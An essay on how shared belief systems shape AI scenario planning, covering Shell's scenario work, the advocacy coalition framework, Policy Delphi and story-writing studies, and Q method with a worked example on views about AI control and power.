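# Shared Belief Systems in AI Scenario Planning

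## What scenarios are and where beliefs enter them

In scenario planning, people prepare for an uncertain future by writing several contrasting accounts of how events could unfold and testing their plans against each one. The French government, the RAND Corporation and the US military took it up in the 1950s, and the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell brought it into business in the 1970s. Governments, companies and research groups now write scenarios about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will advance, whether people will keep control of it, and what states will do about it. Nobody can look up the answers, so the writers fill the gaps with what they already believe, and people who work or campaign together tend to believe similar things. A set of connected beliefs that the members of a group tend to hold together is a shared belief system. These systems affect which futures planners write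 down and which they dismiss.

### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a structured account of one way the future could unfold, written for planning and not as a prediction. An example is a five-page story of how an international treaty on AI came about, who broke it and what followed. A forecast is a statement of how likely an event is, or when it will happen, that someone can later check, such as "There is a 30 per cent chance that an international treaty on AI will exist by 2030."

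Forecasts and scenarios are judged by different standards. Forecasters earn trust by being right. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes scenario planners as usually writing a small set of contrasting stories, each giving a plausible future and its effect on the organisation. The stories contradict one another, so at most one can come true, and every added detail lowers the odds that events will match it. This would be a serious flaw in a forecast, but it is tolerable in a scenario because the writers claim only that the story could happen, not that it probably will. The distinction is less clear in practice. AI 2027, a narrative scenario from 2025, puts dates on its events, so readers have checked it as they would a forecast.

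### What Shell's planners wanted to change

The classic case for scenarios over forecasts comes from Pierre Wack, who ran Shell's work on the business environment from 1971 to 1981. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are often reasonably accurate. Forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will look like today, so their forecasts fail when a company most needs them. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast from five prominent forecasters was that the US economy would grow by 2.1 per cent in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8 per cent.

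Shell's first scenarios were not much use. In France, Wack's team combined two obvious uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the state would open up its oil market, and got four futures that suggested only simplistic and conflicting strategies. In 1971 the planners built a set for top management that covered a wide range, and each scenario was internally consistent, but the managers could do nothing with it.

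In September 1972 the team tried another approach and wrote two families of scenarios. It built the first around a disruption of the oil supply. For the second, it started from what most Shell managers already believed, that there would be enough oil, and worked out what else would have to be true. One of these, the "three-miracles" scenario, required huge finds in every oil province at once, exporting countries willing to drain their reserves and bank the money as it lost value to inflation, and a world without wars or accidents, since there would be no spare capacity to cover them. The planners did not think this could happen. They wrote it to show managers how much would have to go right for their assumption to hold.

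Top management was impressed and adopted the method, but over the following months Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on what they had heard. He concluded that scenarios had to change how managers saw the world. Every manager, he wrote, acts on a mental model, which he called the "microcosm", and unless planners changed it, their scenarios would be "like water on a stone". Companies have such models too. Nippon Steel and the French firm Usinor saw the steel market differently, and each behaved rationally given its own view. From then on, Wack cared less about the scenario document than about decision makers' mental models. Harvard Business Review (2013) still describes the Shell method as never really about prediction.

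Wack's story calls for some caution because he was writing about his own team more than a decade later. By his own account, the oil embargo of October 1973 convinced the managers whom the scenarios had failed to convince. The 1973 scenarios also contained something very close to a forecast, since the planners treated a steep rise in oil prices as certain and left open only its timing, its size and how people would react. Part of Shell's reputation therefore rests on having been right. In *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026) judge that Shell's later scenarios, which senior leaders owned, had a far deeper effect, even if they were perhaps less farsighted. They also judge that the method took root only after the company added training and coordination and redesigned its planning system. According to an article in the magazine strategy+business, most companies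 that write scenarios find it hard to make real decisions from them.

Wack's practical advice to include the readers' existing view of the future among the scenarios still holds up well. He always included a "surprise-free" scenario because managers would reject a set that contained only unfamiliar futures, even though in his experience the surprise-free one rarely happened. A more recent article in MIT Sloan Management Review uses the term "ghost scenario" for the future that users already have in mind, and recommends building scenarios that challenge it directly.

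### Beliefs and their layers

A belief here is anything a person holds to be true or good, such as "AI systems will soon outperform most programmers" or "no company should trade safety for speed". An assumption is a belief that someone's reasoning depends on but that they do not argue for. People can also adopt an assumption for an exercise without believing it, as Shell's planners did with their miracles. A causal belief is about what leads to what, for instance that faster progress weakens human control. A worldview is the most general part of a belief system. It covers what kind of thing AI is (a tool that people use, or an agent with aims of its own), how change happens, and what matters.

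Political scientists have a detailed account of how such beliefs fit together, called the advocacy coalition framework. Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith devised it in the 1980s to explain policy disputes that last a decade or more. An advocacy coalition is a group of people in different positions, such as officials, lobbyists and researchers, who share a belief system and coordinate what they do. Sabatier's definition of a belief system, reproduced in Maricopa Community Colleges' *Advocacy Coalitions*, includes basic values, causal assumptions and perceptions of the problem. In *Theories of the Policy Process* (2007), Sabatier and Christopher Weible arrange beliefs in three layers. The AI examples below are illustrations.

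| Layer | What it covers | An AI example | How hard to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep core | Human nature, the priority of values such as liberty and equality, the proper roles of government and markets | "Markets steer new technology better than governments do" | Very hard; people acquire these beliefs largely in childhood |
| Policy core | The application of such views to a whole policy field | "AI law should put protection from harm ahead of competitiveness" | Also very hard |
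| Secondary | Detailed rules, budgets, problems in one place or programme | "Makers of hiring software should file test results every year" | Easiest; change takes less evidence and agreement among fewer people |

Sabatier and Weible give a psychological reason why the upper layers of belief resist change. People screen out information that doesn't fit their existing beliefs, so opposed coalitions draw different lessons from the same report. People also remember defeats more than victories. Together these tendencies produce what they call the "devil shift", in which each side sees its opponents as more wicked and more powerful than they probably are. Anyone who convenes a mixed panel on AI will probably see some of this, and a briefing paper may not prevent it. The panel may still agree on details. In the dispute over land around Lake Tahoe, for example, people who disagreed about whether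 to develop or preserve it might still agree to restrict building on steep slopes where erosion is severe.

Someone's view of markets is an unreliable guide to their view on test results. Sabatier and Weible warn against this kind of inference: conservatives who generally prefer markets sometimes back substantial state intervention on water pollution. The inference is weaker still in new fields. *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems* (Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2025) surveyed organisations involved in three young Swiss disputes, over fracking, food waste and antibiotic resistance. It grouped the organisations once by core beliefs and once by the specific measures they favoured, and the groupings did not match. In the fracking case, six green and left-wing organisations stood apart on core beliefs, and four other organisations stood apart on the measures.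 None of the three cases concerns AI, the samples were small (22 to 47 organisations), and the study did not run the same test on older disputes. But many AI questions are similarly new to the agenda, and a scenario team would do well to ask about each layer of belief separately.

The European Union's AI Act is a useful case for studying layers of belief in AI policy. In the master's thesis *What Survives Legalisation*, Lake (2026) compared responses to the European Commission's 2020 consultation with the law that followed in 2024. Disagreement clustered around coherent sets of beliefs that cut across industry, civil society and public authorities. Views expressed in terms of oversight and administrative duties were more visible in the law than broad claims about values or strategy. Lake looked at only two moments, so the thesis cannot show whether anyone changed their mind, but it gives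 planners a reason not to infer a group's deeper beliefs from the final text of a law.

The framework is still widely used, and Jenkins-Smith and Weible's *The Advocacy Coalition Framework* (2025) brings together three decades of applications and revisions. Some scholars doubt that belief comes first. *Emotion and the Advocacy Coalition Framework* (2026) argues that emotion often draws people into a coalition before their beliefs align, or even if they never do. If so, a questionnaire about beliefs will miss part of what holds a group together.

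### Sociotechnical imaginaries

Writers on AI futures often use a related term, "sociotechnical imaginary", which differs in meaning from a shared belief system. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced it in 2009 to describe the visions of social life that nations express in their scientific and technological projects. In *Negotiating the future of AI*, Richter (2026) quotes Jasanoff's broader 2015 definition: "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures".

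An imaginary is a picture of a future that people want, whereas a belief system also includes their fears, values and ideas about causes. An imaginary also has institutions that fund it, build for it and write it into policy. A dozen campaigners with no money or influence can share a belief system, but their vision does not become an imaginary in Jasanoff's sense until institutions take it up. Richter illustrates the difference between rhetoric and institutional backing with Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach's comparison of national AI strategies, which found that the United States, China, France and Germany tell very similar stories about AI but have strikingly different imaginaries. Bareis and Katzenbach also describe a lock-in, in which past spending creates pressure for returns. This matters for scenario exercises inside ministries, since staff who have spent years funding one future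 will not find it easy to write others.

Some authors use the term "imaginary" more loosely. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three "imaginaries" of AI risk, using one text for each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that AI could wipe out humanity and calls for international limits. Marc Andreessen celebrates faster technology and open markets in his manifesto. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) wants technology to serve marginalised communities and wants those communities to be free to refuse harmful systems. The contrast is useful, but one text cannot show that a vision is collectively held, let alone that institutions have stabilised it. MIRI's text is also mostly about a future to avoid. "Shared belief system" would be a safer label for all three.

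### Five points of entry

Beliefs enter a scenario through the question planners ask, the drivers they choose, how they think those drivers affect each other, what they consider plausible, and how they value the outcome. A driver is a factor that planners think will shape the future, such as the speed of AI progress.

The officials start by asking how the country's companies can keep up with the leading AI developers. People ask this when they already think falling behind is the main danger. Had they asked what the ministry would do if the most capable systems stopped obeying their operators, the same staff with the same evidence would have written different scenarios. Shell made a milder version of this mistake in the 1960s. The managers who designed its six-year planning system had unknowingly fitted it to a world of "more of the same".

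The officials choose the speed of AI progress, access to advanced chips and the strictness of regulation as drivers. Nobody proposes public opposition to AI or how well people can control the systems, so neither varies in any of the scenarios, and a later plausibility check will not add them. The officials also decide what to treat as fixed. Wack separated real uncertainties from "predetermined" elements, which are the consequences of things that have already happened. For example, after heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, an observer knows roughly when the flood will reach the cities downstream. The officials treat continued rapid progress in AI as predetermined. They may be right, but experts disagree about AI progress, so it is less certain than the flood in Wack's example.

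The next question is what affects what. The officials believe that strict rules slow companies down, and this belief rules out every future that has both strict rules and a thriving AI industry. The view is common, and Lake describes it as one side of the European debate. The other side wants strong safeguards in advance because AI systems spread quickly and their harms are hard to reverse. A team that thought clear rules would win over nervous customers would keep the combination and have to plan for it.

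In one draft, the largest AI powers agree to cap the computing power developers may use to train a new model. The minister's advisers strike it out as unrealistic. They may be right, but people in their position have been wrong before. Chermack and colleagues summarise an insider's study of NASA's Johnson Space Center, where a hand-picked team wrote three futures that accounted for emerging commercial and foreign space capabilities. Many of the center's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, which kept the center's traditional assumptions. The center later took up one of the rejected ideas, a role for itself as an "integrator" linking NASA with commercial and international partners. This is a single case reported by an insider, but it shows how easily people can call a scenario implausible because it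 is unlike their experience.

In the scenario that survives, domestic companies prosper by renting AI systems from two foreign suppliers, and the ministry counts this as a success. A reader who shares the values of Andreessen's manifesto would probably agree, since the economy grows. A reader who shares DAIR's values would want to know who lost work or bargaining power, and whether anyone had asked them. A reader who shares MIRI's values would see a country paying two companies to build something that could kill everyone. All three could accept every event in the scenario, so better data on chips or growth would not settle their disagreement.

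## Choosing participants and asking what they believe

The officials could have learned what those three readers valued by inviting people like them and asking before writing anything. The easiest people to invite are the ones a team already knows. For a ministry, these are other officials, a few consultants and the companies that lobby it. Scenarios based on their answers will contain the beliefs they share.

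### Whom to invite

Cairns and Wright, in *Making scenario interventions matter*, recommend listing everyone who can affect the issue and everyone it may affect, now or later, and sorting them by power and interest. "Players" have a lot of both, "context setters" have power but little current interest, and "subjects" have a strong interest but little power. If a ministry were writing scenarios about AI in the benefits system, the players would include the software suppliers and the finance ministry. A court that has not yet heard a case about automated decisions would be a context setter. The claimants and the clerks who now handle their cases would be subjects.

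Labels such as "industry" are too broad for this purpose. A company that trains the largest AI models, a start-up that rents them and a hospital that buys the start-up's product may want quite different rules. People's positions on the grid can also change. If the ministry proposes something radical, the court may take an interest, and the claimants may gain an ally.

Cairns and Wright would ideally have all the groups talk face to face, though they say this is unusual. Adam Kahane's Mont Fleur exercise in South Africa came close. Farming communities in India, Indonesia and the Philippines instead wrote their own scenarios. People may speak more freely in their own exercise, but more powerful people can ignore or undo the result. Cairns and Wright want the most senior representatives of each group to take part, because head offices may have plans that conflict with what their local delegates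 agree to.

There is little evidence that wide participation changes what happens afterwards. Cairns and Wright cite a review of 23 participatory projects from 2003 to 2014 that found effects lasting more than a year in only two. In *Participatory scenario planning*, Hamann, Hichert and Sitas also find it hard to link such exercises to practical results, and say the collaboration usually matters more than the scenarios. A wide panel takes a lot of organising for such modest results, but it is still worth having if the aim is to learn what different groups believe.

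### Four ways of asking

A team can interview people, send them a questionnaire, run a Policy Delphi or ask them to write scenarios. A Policy Delphi is a series of anonymous questionnaires meant to bring out opposing views. Murray Turoff described it in 1970 as a variation on the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of questions, with feedback between rounds, usually to reach a consensus. The table shows how each method might approach the subject of AI and office work.

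| Method | A possible question | What it brings out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | "How will your department's work change by 2035, and why do you think so?" | Reasons, and assumptions that emerge when the interviewer keeps asking why | Breadth, since few people can take part; also anything people will not say to the interviewer's face |
| Questionnaire | "AI will reduce the number of office jobs by 2035. Agree or disagree, from 1 to 5?" | How common a belief is, and which beliefs go together | Reasons, and any issue the questionnaire's writers did not think of |
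| Policy Delphi | "How likely is this, and how desirable? Why?" A later round puts the reasons to the whole panel | Opposing arguments, including those that people would not make in front of a superior | The views of people who decline or drop out; panels are often small |
| Written scenario | "Write a story about someone who works in an office in 2035." | What people notice without prompting, and what they think leads to what | Comparable answers; an issue missing from a story may still matter to its writer |

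Answers can be sorted statistically only if they have a common form, as they do in Severin Field's survey of AI experts and in Q method, where people rank statements. Forecasting panels are better suited to questions about dates and odds. A team with enough time can combine methods, for instance by interviewing people to collect statements in their own words and then asking a larger group to respond to those statements.

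### A Policy Delphi on European AI governance

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, ran what they believe is the first Policy Delphi specifically on AI governance. They tested their topics at an expert roundtable in Brussels in October 2023. In April 2024 they emailed 203 people from universities, think tanks, companies, the European Commission and the European Parliament, and 22 answered the first questionnaire.

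The first questionnaire had 18 items. Eight were statements about the future, such as one predicting that the EU would set up citizen panels on AI. Respondents rated how likely and how desirable each statement was, using a five-point scale for each rating. Other items asked them to rank risks or priorities, and every item had a box for comments. After reading the scores and comments, the team wrote a second, shorter questionnaire about particular policies. They left out the ranking items, which people had found hard to answer. Nineteen people answered this round in May and June. Twelve of them had also answered the first, so the panel totaled 29 people, or one in seven of those invited.

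The team broke with usual practice in two ways. It gave the panel only general findings from the first round because there was a great deal of material, and it let new people join in the second round because it wanted as many perspectives as possible. But panellists had little chance to answer one another's arguments, so the exercise was closer to two linked surveys than to a debate.

To score consensus, the researchers added up the answers at neighbouring points on the scale, such as "likely" and "very likely". A combined share of about 80 per cent counted as high consensus, 70 per cent as medium and 60 per cent as low. With so few people, one answer could change the label. Eighteen of the 22 first-round respondents thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, which counted as high consensus. If one of them had answered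 "neutral", it would have been medium. The panel also reached "high consensus" on whether governments would severely restrict ever larger AI models within a few years, but 41 per cent had answered "unlikely" and another 41 per cent "neutral". The labels are therefore best read alongside the spread of answers.

The panel's clearest result was a gap between what people wanted and what they expected. Eighty-six per cent thought it desirable to have strong global institutions or treaties on AI by the end of the decade, but only six of the 22 thought this likely. Citizen panels showed a similar gap. Other scenario teams could easily ask participants to rate each statement for both desirability and likelihood. A team that kept only the likely futures would discard some that its panel most wanted, and one that asked only about desirability would not know which futures its panel thought unlikely.

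The experts also agreed on enforcement, with 84 per cent rating resources for the enforcing authorities as important to keeping EU rules useful as the technology changed. Only half said the same of regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. Eighty per cent rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation. The experts were divided on whether international cooperation should focus on the risks of the most advanced systems, and on whether other countries would copy the EU's rules. Fifty-eight per cent favoured regulating chips and computing power, and 21 per cent opposed it.

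Some disagreements appeared only in the comments. The experts gave similar scores for how risky AI was, but some were thinking of harms to society in the next few years and others of threats to human survival.

Only three of the 29 participants came from business, two in the first round and one in the second. One of them called the AI Act "Too complex, definitions too broad and ambiguous". With more such respondents, the results on regulation could have been quite different. About 20 people answered the question on self-regulation, so five more from business, all in favour of it, would have cut the share against it to under 65 per cent, which is low consensus. The same doubt applies to the finding that only four of 22 expected EU rules to hinder innovation and drive companies and talent abroad. Ojanen and colleagues accept that the make-up of the panel may have inflated its faith in regulation.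 They think the result on enforcement is safer, since companies want legal certainty too, which is a reasonable guess about people who mostly did not reply. The study is best read as a record of what a group of researchers, campaigners and officials believed in mid-2024, before the Commission proposed loosening its digital rules in 2025.

### Letting people write their own futures

The Delphi panel reacted to statements the researchers had written. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2024), in *Anticipating impacts*, instead asked people to write stories about how generative AI, which produces text, images and video, would affect the news. In August and September 2023 they recruited EU residents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. One group represented news consumers, another had worked as journalists, copywriters or creative writers, and a third worked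 in information technology. Participants read a short introduction to the technology and wrote at least 1,000 characters. They then said what could reduce the risks in their story, and whether a legal duty to label AI-made content would change the story. The researchers collected 156 stories and removed 20 that were off topic and 17 that an AI system had probably written. That left 119 stories, from 35 news consumers, 41 content creators and 43 technology developers.

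All three groups wrote about lost jobs, fake news and a more divided society. Beyond that, their futures differed:

- News consumers wrote most about personal harm, such as addiction and mental distress, and about no longer knowing which news to trust.
- Content creators gave the most detailed picture of declining journalism. They were also the group most concerned to protect copyright, and the most doubtful about labels: 29 per cent thought labelling would not work, against 18 per cent of developers and 15 per cent of news consumers.
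- Developers were the ones who raised hacking and loss of control over AI. They proposed far more technical remedies than the others, such as automated fact-checking, and often suggested that developers and journalists work together.

Part of this difference comes from the study's design. The researchers told each group to write about a main character in its own role, because people in a pilot had struggled to imagine unfamiliar characters. A developer writing about a developer will probably mention security. The researchers also looked for negative effects, so the study gives little idea of what the groups hoped for. Most participants were white and well educated. Nobody mentioned the environmental harm of AI, which experts often raise, but this does not show that nobody cared, because the task directed them towards the media.

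People's stories show what they expect, but not always why it matters to them. A later study, *My Future with My Chatbot* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2024), asked 106 US residents to write stories about personal chatbots and then explain how the effects they described related to the kind of society they wanted. Forty-seven stories described benefits for individuals, but only five described benefits for society. Harms were split more evenly, with 40 stories describing harms to individuals and 26 describing harms to society. Some participants' explanations included a more general belief behind the story. One participant, who was worried about the power of big companies, believed that "people are making tech just to make it because it will sell".

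The main practical problem is that participants can have a chatbot write their story. In the US study the researchers challenged 16 people whose texts a detection tool had flagged, and 14 withdrew. AI systems write much better now, so it is safer to have people write in person or tell their stories aloud.

### Reaching unstated assumptions

All these methods depend on people knowing what they believe and being willing to say it. Some assumptions are so familiar that nobody thinks to mention them. One way to find them is to write down the ghost scenario that leaders already have in mind. *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, by Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, describes how two companies did this.

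At Fazer, a Finnish food company, the strategy team interviewed senior managers and listed 15 assumptions that they all agreed the business was making, many of them about the supply of raw materials. Managers then helped to choose three or four to focus on. Unum, which sells employee benefits in the UK, used strategy documents, board minutes, company announcements, a survey and interviews to find out what its executives believed. They largely expected current trends to continue, with moderate disruption to jobs from AI. At a workshop, groups received cards with opposing claims, for example that AI would create highly skilled jobs or displace workers on a large scale, and worked out a chain of events leading to 2040. The final set included the ghost scenario, which represented the executives' own view, and three alternatives they could compare it with.

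Both companies report that the exercise helped them, but a manager from each co-wrote the article. The method is also limited to what leaders assume, so it will not reveal a belief that only clerks or customers hold.

A ministry could apply the same method to its contracts and budgets. If it has signed a ten-year deal with one foreign AI supplier, it is assuming that the supplier will survive, that prices will stay affordable and that the supplier's government will keep allowing exports, though its officials may never have discussed these assumptions.

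Causal layered analysis, which the futures researcher Sohail Inayatullah set out in 1998, looks for what underlies the claims people do make. It examines a claim at four layers, from what people say openly to an image they may not notice they are using. The example here applies it to the claim that Europe is losing the AI race.

| Layer | What it contains | In this claim |
|---|---|---|
| Litany | The headline and the figures people repeat | Most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese |
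| Systemic causes | Economic, legal and technical explanations | Too little investment, a fragmented market, dependence on foreign chips |
| Worldview | What people must believe for this to matter | Countries compete for technological leadership, and those that fall behind become dependent |
| Myth or metaphor | The image or story underneath | A race with one track, one finishing line and one winner |

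The team then changes the metaphor and works back up. One academic on the European Delphi panel wanted to "extract Europe from the AI race mentality", and others called for a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory that European states fund together. If AI is a shared laboratory and not a race, the worldview is that countries gain by pooling knowledge. The team would then examine weak joint funding and closed data as causes, and the headline might be that Europe has no public laboratory able to build advanced AI. This gives the team the start of a scenario it would have missed if it had kept to the original claim.

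Sabatier sorts beliefs into layers by how hard they are to change, whereas Inayatullah sorts them by how openly people express them. The weakness of causal layered analysis is that the analyst has to choose the metaphor underlying a claim. Another analyst might choose a fortress for the same claim, and no test would settle which was right. It is fairer to let the people who made the claim do the analysis, or at least correct it.

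### What goes wrong, and what to do about it

Leading statements push people towards an answer. One item in the European study proposed that the EU should "proactively" regulate chips and computing power "instead of merely focusing on the downstream use cases of AI". The word "merely" makes the alternative sound inadequate, so few people would defend it. A neutral version would be "The EU should regulate access to the chips and computing power used to train AI systems." Another item claimed both that EU rules would hinder innovation and that companies, investors and skilled workers would leave as a result. Someone who believed only the first claim had no good answer, so the item should have been split in two. It would help to have a few people from opposing camps read the draft and mark any wording they think unfair. The Brussels roundtable confirmed the general direction of the questions,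 which is a much weaker check.

Vague terms can create false agreement. Some people use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean software that can do most office work, and others use it to mean a system that outperforms humans at everything. People in both groups might say that AGI will arrive by 2035 while expecting very different worlds. A questionnaire can replace the term with a specific statement, such as "By 2035 an AI system will be able to do any task that office workers now do on a computer, at least as well and at no greater cost." It can ask separately what people mean by AGI, because their definition may itself be part of their belief system. Words like "robust" and "severely", which appear in the European statements, need the same treatment. Instructions can also be misread, and Ojanen and colleagues had to drop an item because some people had rated each option while others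 had ranked them.

When a group is missing, a general invitation will probably not bring it in. The team can reserve places for each group, keep recruiting until they are filled, and work through organisations that people already trust. Hamann and colleagues also warn about language barriers and poor internet access. If a group still does not come, the report should give each group's results separately and avoid calling the overall figure a consensus. Cairns and Wright suggest asking some of those present to play the role of the absent group. In one set of experiments, role-playing predicted decisions far better than just thinking about what others would do. But if officials play benefits claimants, the report should not present the result as what claimants believe, because the answers still come from officials.

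Powerful participants are harder to deal with because the exercise needs them. Without them the scenarios may have no effect, as happened at NASA's Johnson Space Center, but when they take part, they can decide what counts as a sensible remark. Cairns and Wright draw on Bent Flyvbjerg's study of a Danish urban renewal project, where powerful people often acted on their interests and came up with rational arguments for their actions afterwards. Hamann and colleagues add that a badly run exercise can entrench the existing hierarchy. Anonymity helps, so it makes sense to collect written answers first, show everyone the full range of views without names, and only then hold a meeting with a facilitator who does not work for any of the participants.

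None of this limits the power of whoever runs the exercise, since they choose the question. In both rounds, Ojanen and colleagues asked the panel which important issues they had left out. A team could ask claimants and clerks, as well as experts, the same thing before it writes the first questionnaire.

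## Grouping the answers into shared belief systems

Once it has asked everyone, the ministry will have several hundred separate opinions. To find out whether they contain shared belief systems, it has to check whether one answer helps to predict another. Suppose people who expect AI to escape human control also tend to want a treaty and to distrust the big developers. Those three beliefs would then form a shared belief system. If people's views on control don't help predict their views on treaties, the ministry has only separate opinions on those two questions, however strongly people hold them.

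The usual measure of how closely the answers to two questions are related is the correlation coefficient. It ranges from +1, when the answers rise and fall together exactly, through 0, when they have no consistent relation, to −1, when one rises exactly as the other falls. It can only detect links between beliefs on which people differ. If everyone on the panel assumes that AI will keep improving quickly, that assumption won't correlate with anything, though it may affect the scenarios more than any belief that does. A team should therefore look for unanimous answers before calculating correlations.

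### Correlating statements or correlating people

One way to look for groups is to correlate the statements. The team checks whether people who agree that AI companies have too much power also agree that the state should build its own AI systems, and clusters the statements that go together. The other way, called Q method, is to correlate the people. The team checks whether Anna ranks the statements in much the same order as Ben, and groups the people whose rankings are similar. The psychologist William Stephenson proposed Q method in 1935. Its users call the first approach "R methodology", and *Profiling Internet Users' Participation in Social Change Agendas* gives the usual argument against it, that the researchers fix the categories in advance.

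The two can give different pictures of the same panel. Height and weight correlate among adults, but most adults are somewhere in the middle rather than in a tall, heavy group or a short, light one. In the same way, two beliefs can go together on average without a distinct group of people holding both.

### Q method step by step

The team first collects what people say about the subject, in interviews or documents, and chooses a set of statements that covers the range of views. Each participant then ranks the statements on a fixed grid. In this invented example, six people rank nine statements, and each person must give one statement −2, two −1, three 0, two +1 and one +2.

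| Statement | Anna | Ben | Carla | David | Elif | Farid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI will do most office work by 2035 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2. People will always be able to switch off a misbehaving AI system | +1 | +2 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Strict rules help AI companies in the long run | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 4. The greatest danger is falling behind other countries | +2 | +1 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
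| 5. A few companies will have too much power | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +2 | +1 |
| 6. AI systems will develop aims of their own | −2 | −2 | +2 | +2 | −1 | −2 |
| 7. Governments will agree to limit the most powerful systems | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. The people affected should decide where AI is used | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| 9. Progress in AI will soon slow down | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

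The next step is to correlate each person's answers with everyone else's. Everyone uses the same nine numbers, which add up to 0 and whose squares add up to 12, so the correlation between two people is 1 − D/24, where D is the sum of the squared differences between their answers. Anna and Ben differ by one point on four statements (2, 4, 7 and 8), so D is 4 and their correlation is 0.83. Anna and Carla differ on every statement, by four points on statement 6, so D is 40 and their correlation is −0.67.

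| | Anna | Ben | Carla | David | Elif |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0.83 | | | | |
| Carla | −0.67 | −0.83 | | | |
| David | −0.67 | −0.67 | 0.83 | | |
| Elif | −0.33 | −0.08 | 0.25 | 0.25 | |
| Farid | −0.17 | 0.08 | −0.17 | −0.25 | 0.75 |

Three pairs stand out: Anna and Ben, Carla and David, and Elif and Farid. The correlation of 0.25 between Elif and Carla could easily be chance, as could any correlation smaller than about 0.65 with only nine statements. With 30 statements the threshold falls to about 0.36, which is one reason to use more than nine.

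A reader can see the groups in the table when there are six people, but 40 people produce 780 correlations, so the team uses factor analysis, which summarises many correlations with a few underlying patterns. *Software Engineering Research Community Viewpoints on Rapid Reviews* (2019) describes a factor in Q method as the ranking of a hypothetical participant who best represents people with similar views. Each real person's loading on the factor is the correlation between their ranking and the hypothetical one.

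Principal component analysis, a standard form of factor analysis, gives two main factors. Anna and Ben load at about +0.9 on the first factor, and Carla and David at about −0.9. Elif and Farid load at about +0.9 on the second. The first factor therefore contains two nearly opposite viewpoints, which an analyst would normally describe separately. Analysts also usually rotate the factors, redrawing the axes so that each person loads heavily on one factor and lightly on the rest. They can do this by a mathematical rule or by hand, and *Patterns of Sociotechnical Design Preferences of Chatbots for Intergenerational Collaborative Innovation* (2022) notes that rotation by hand depends on the researcher's judgement.

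In the last step, the team interprets each group's views by reading what it ranked highest and lowest alongside the participants' comments. Anna and Ben fear falling behind and trust the off switch. Carla and David expect AI systems to develop aims of their own. Elif and Farid care most about who holds power and who gets a say. They share Anna and Ben's doubt that AI will have its own aims, and they agree with Carla and David that the race between countries is not the greatest danger.

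Correlating the statements in the same table gives −0.86 between the off switch (statement 2) and AI having its own aims (statement 6). A team that relied on this correlation alone might conclude that the panel had two camps, those who think AI is controllable and those who don't, and overlook Elif and Farid.

Forced ranking also avoids a problem with ordinary questionnaires, where some people agree with almost everything and so make unrelated statements appear to go together. Ranking makes people choose, but it hides how strongly they feel. Someone who thinks all nine statements are urgent and someone who finds them all slightly interesting can produce the same ranking. A short interview afterwards helps with this and also shows whether Anna and Ben trust the off switch for the same reason.

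Mandolesi, Zanoli and Esposito (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Agriculture*, used Q method to study views on AI in sustainable farming. Twenty stakeholders, including farmers, nutritionists, journalists and health professionals, ranked 30 statements. The analysis gave four viewpoints: the Concerned Skeptic, the Critical Adopter, the Responsible Environmentalist and the Technological Optimist. All four groups worried about the digital divide and unequal access to the technology. A scenario team could treat the viewpoints as four sets of assumptions and include unequal access in every scenario. It could not tell how common each viewpoint is among farmers, because the 20 participants were chosen for variety and do not represent farmers as a whole. The researchers also chose the viewpoints' names, and "Responsible Environmentalist" is a kinder label than "Concerned Skeptic".

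### How many groups to accept

Analysts have to decide how many factors to keep. They usually drop any factor with an eigenvalue, the sum of its squared loadings, below 1, because it accounts for less variation than a single person's ranking. In the invented example, the first two eigenvalues are about 3.3 and 1.8 and the other four add up to less than 1, so this rule keeps two factors. A second rule keeps a factor only if at least two people load mainly on it. Humphrey's rule keeps a factor only if the product of its two highest loadings, ignoring signs, is more than twice the standard error, which is 1 divided by the square root of the number of statements.

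The rules for keeping a factor can conflict. In *Identifying the Barriers to Human-Centered Design in the Workplace* (2024), a Q study of designers, five factors had eigenvalues above 1, but only one participant defined the fourth. Paciaroni's *Trust Me, Trust Me Not* (2022), a study of how far Estonian civil servants trust AI in government, reported factors 1, 2a, 2b, 3a and 3b. The labels suggest that he split two factors with opposite ends, as the example above would require, and some of the resulting factors had only one person each. One person's ranking could still inspire a scenario, but a team should report it as that person's view, not as a shared belief system.

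A team that has already promised the minister four scenarios will be tempted to find four groups. It can guard against this by choosing its rules for identifying groups before it sees the rankings. It can then repeat the analysis with one more factor, with one fewer, and with each participant left out in turn, and keep only the groups that persist. Showing each group its own description and asking whether its members recognise themselves takes little effort and finds mistakes that eigenvalues cannot reveal.

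### Field's survey of AI experts

The best-known attempt to find belief systems among AI experts took the other approach, correlating statements. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) asked why some experts think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity while others put the chance, known informally as P(doom), near zero. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He also wrote to about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, which funded the survey. About 10 per cent (111 people) responded.

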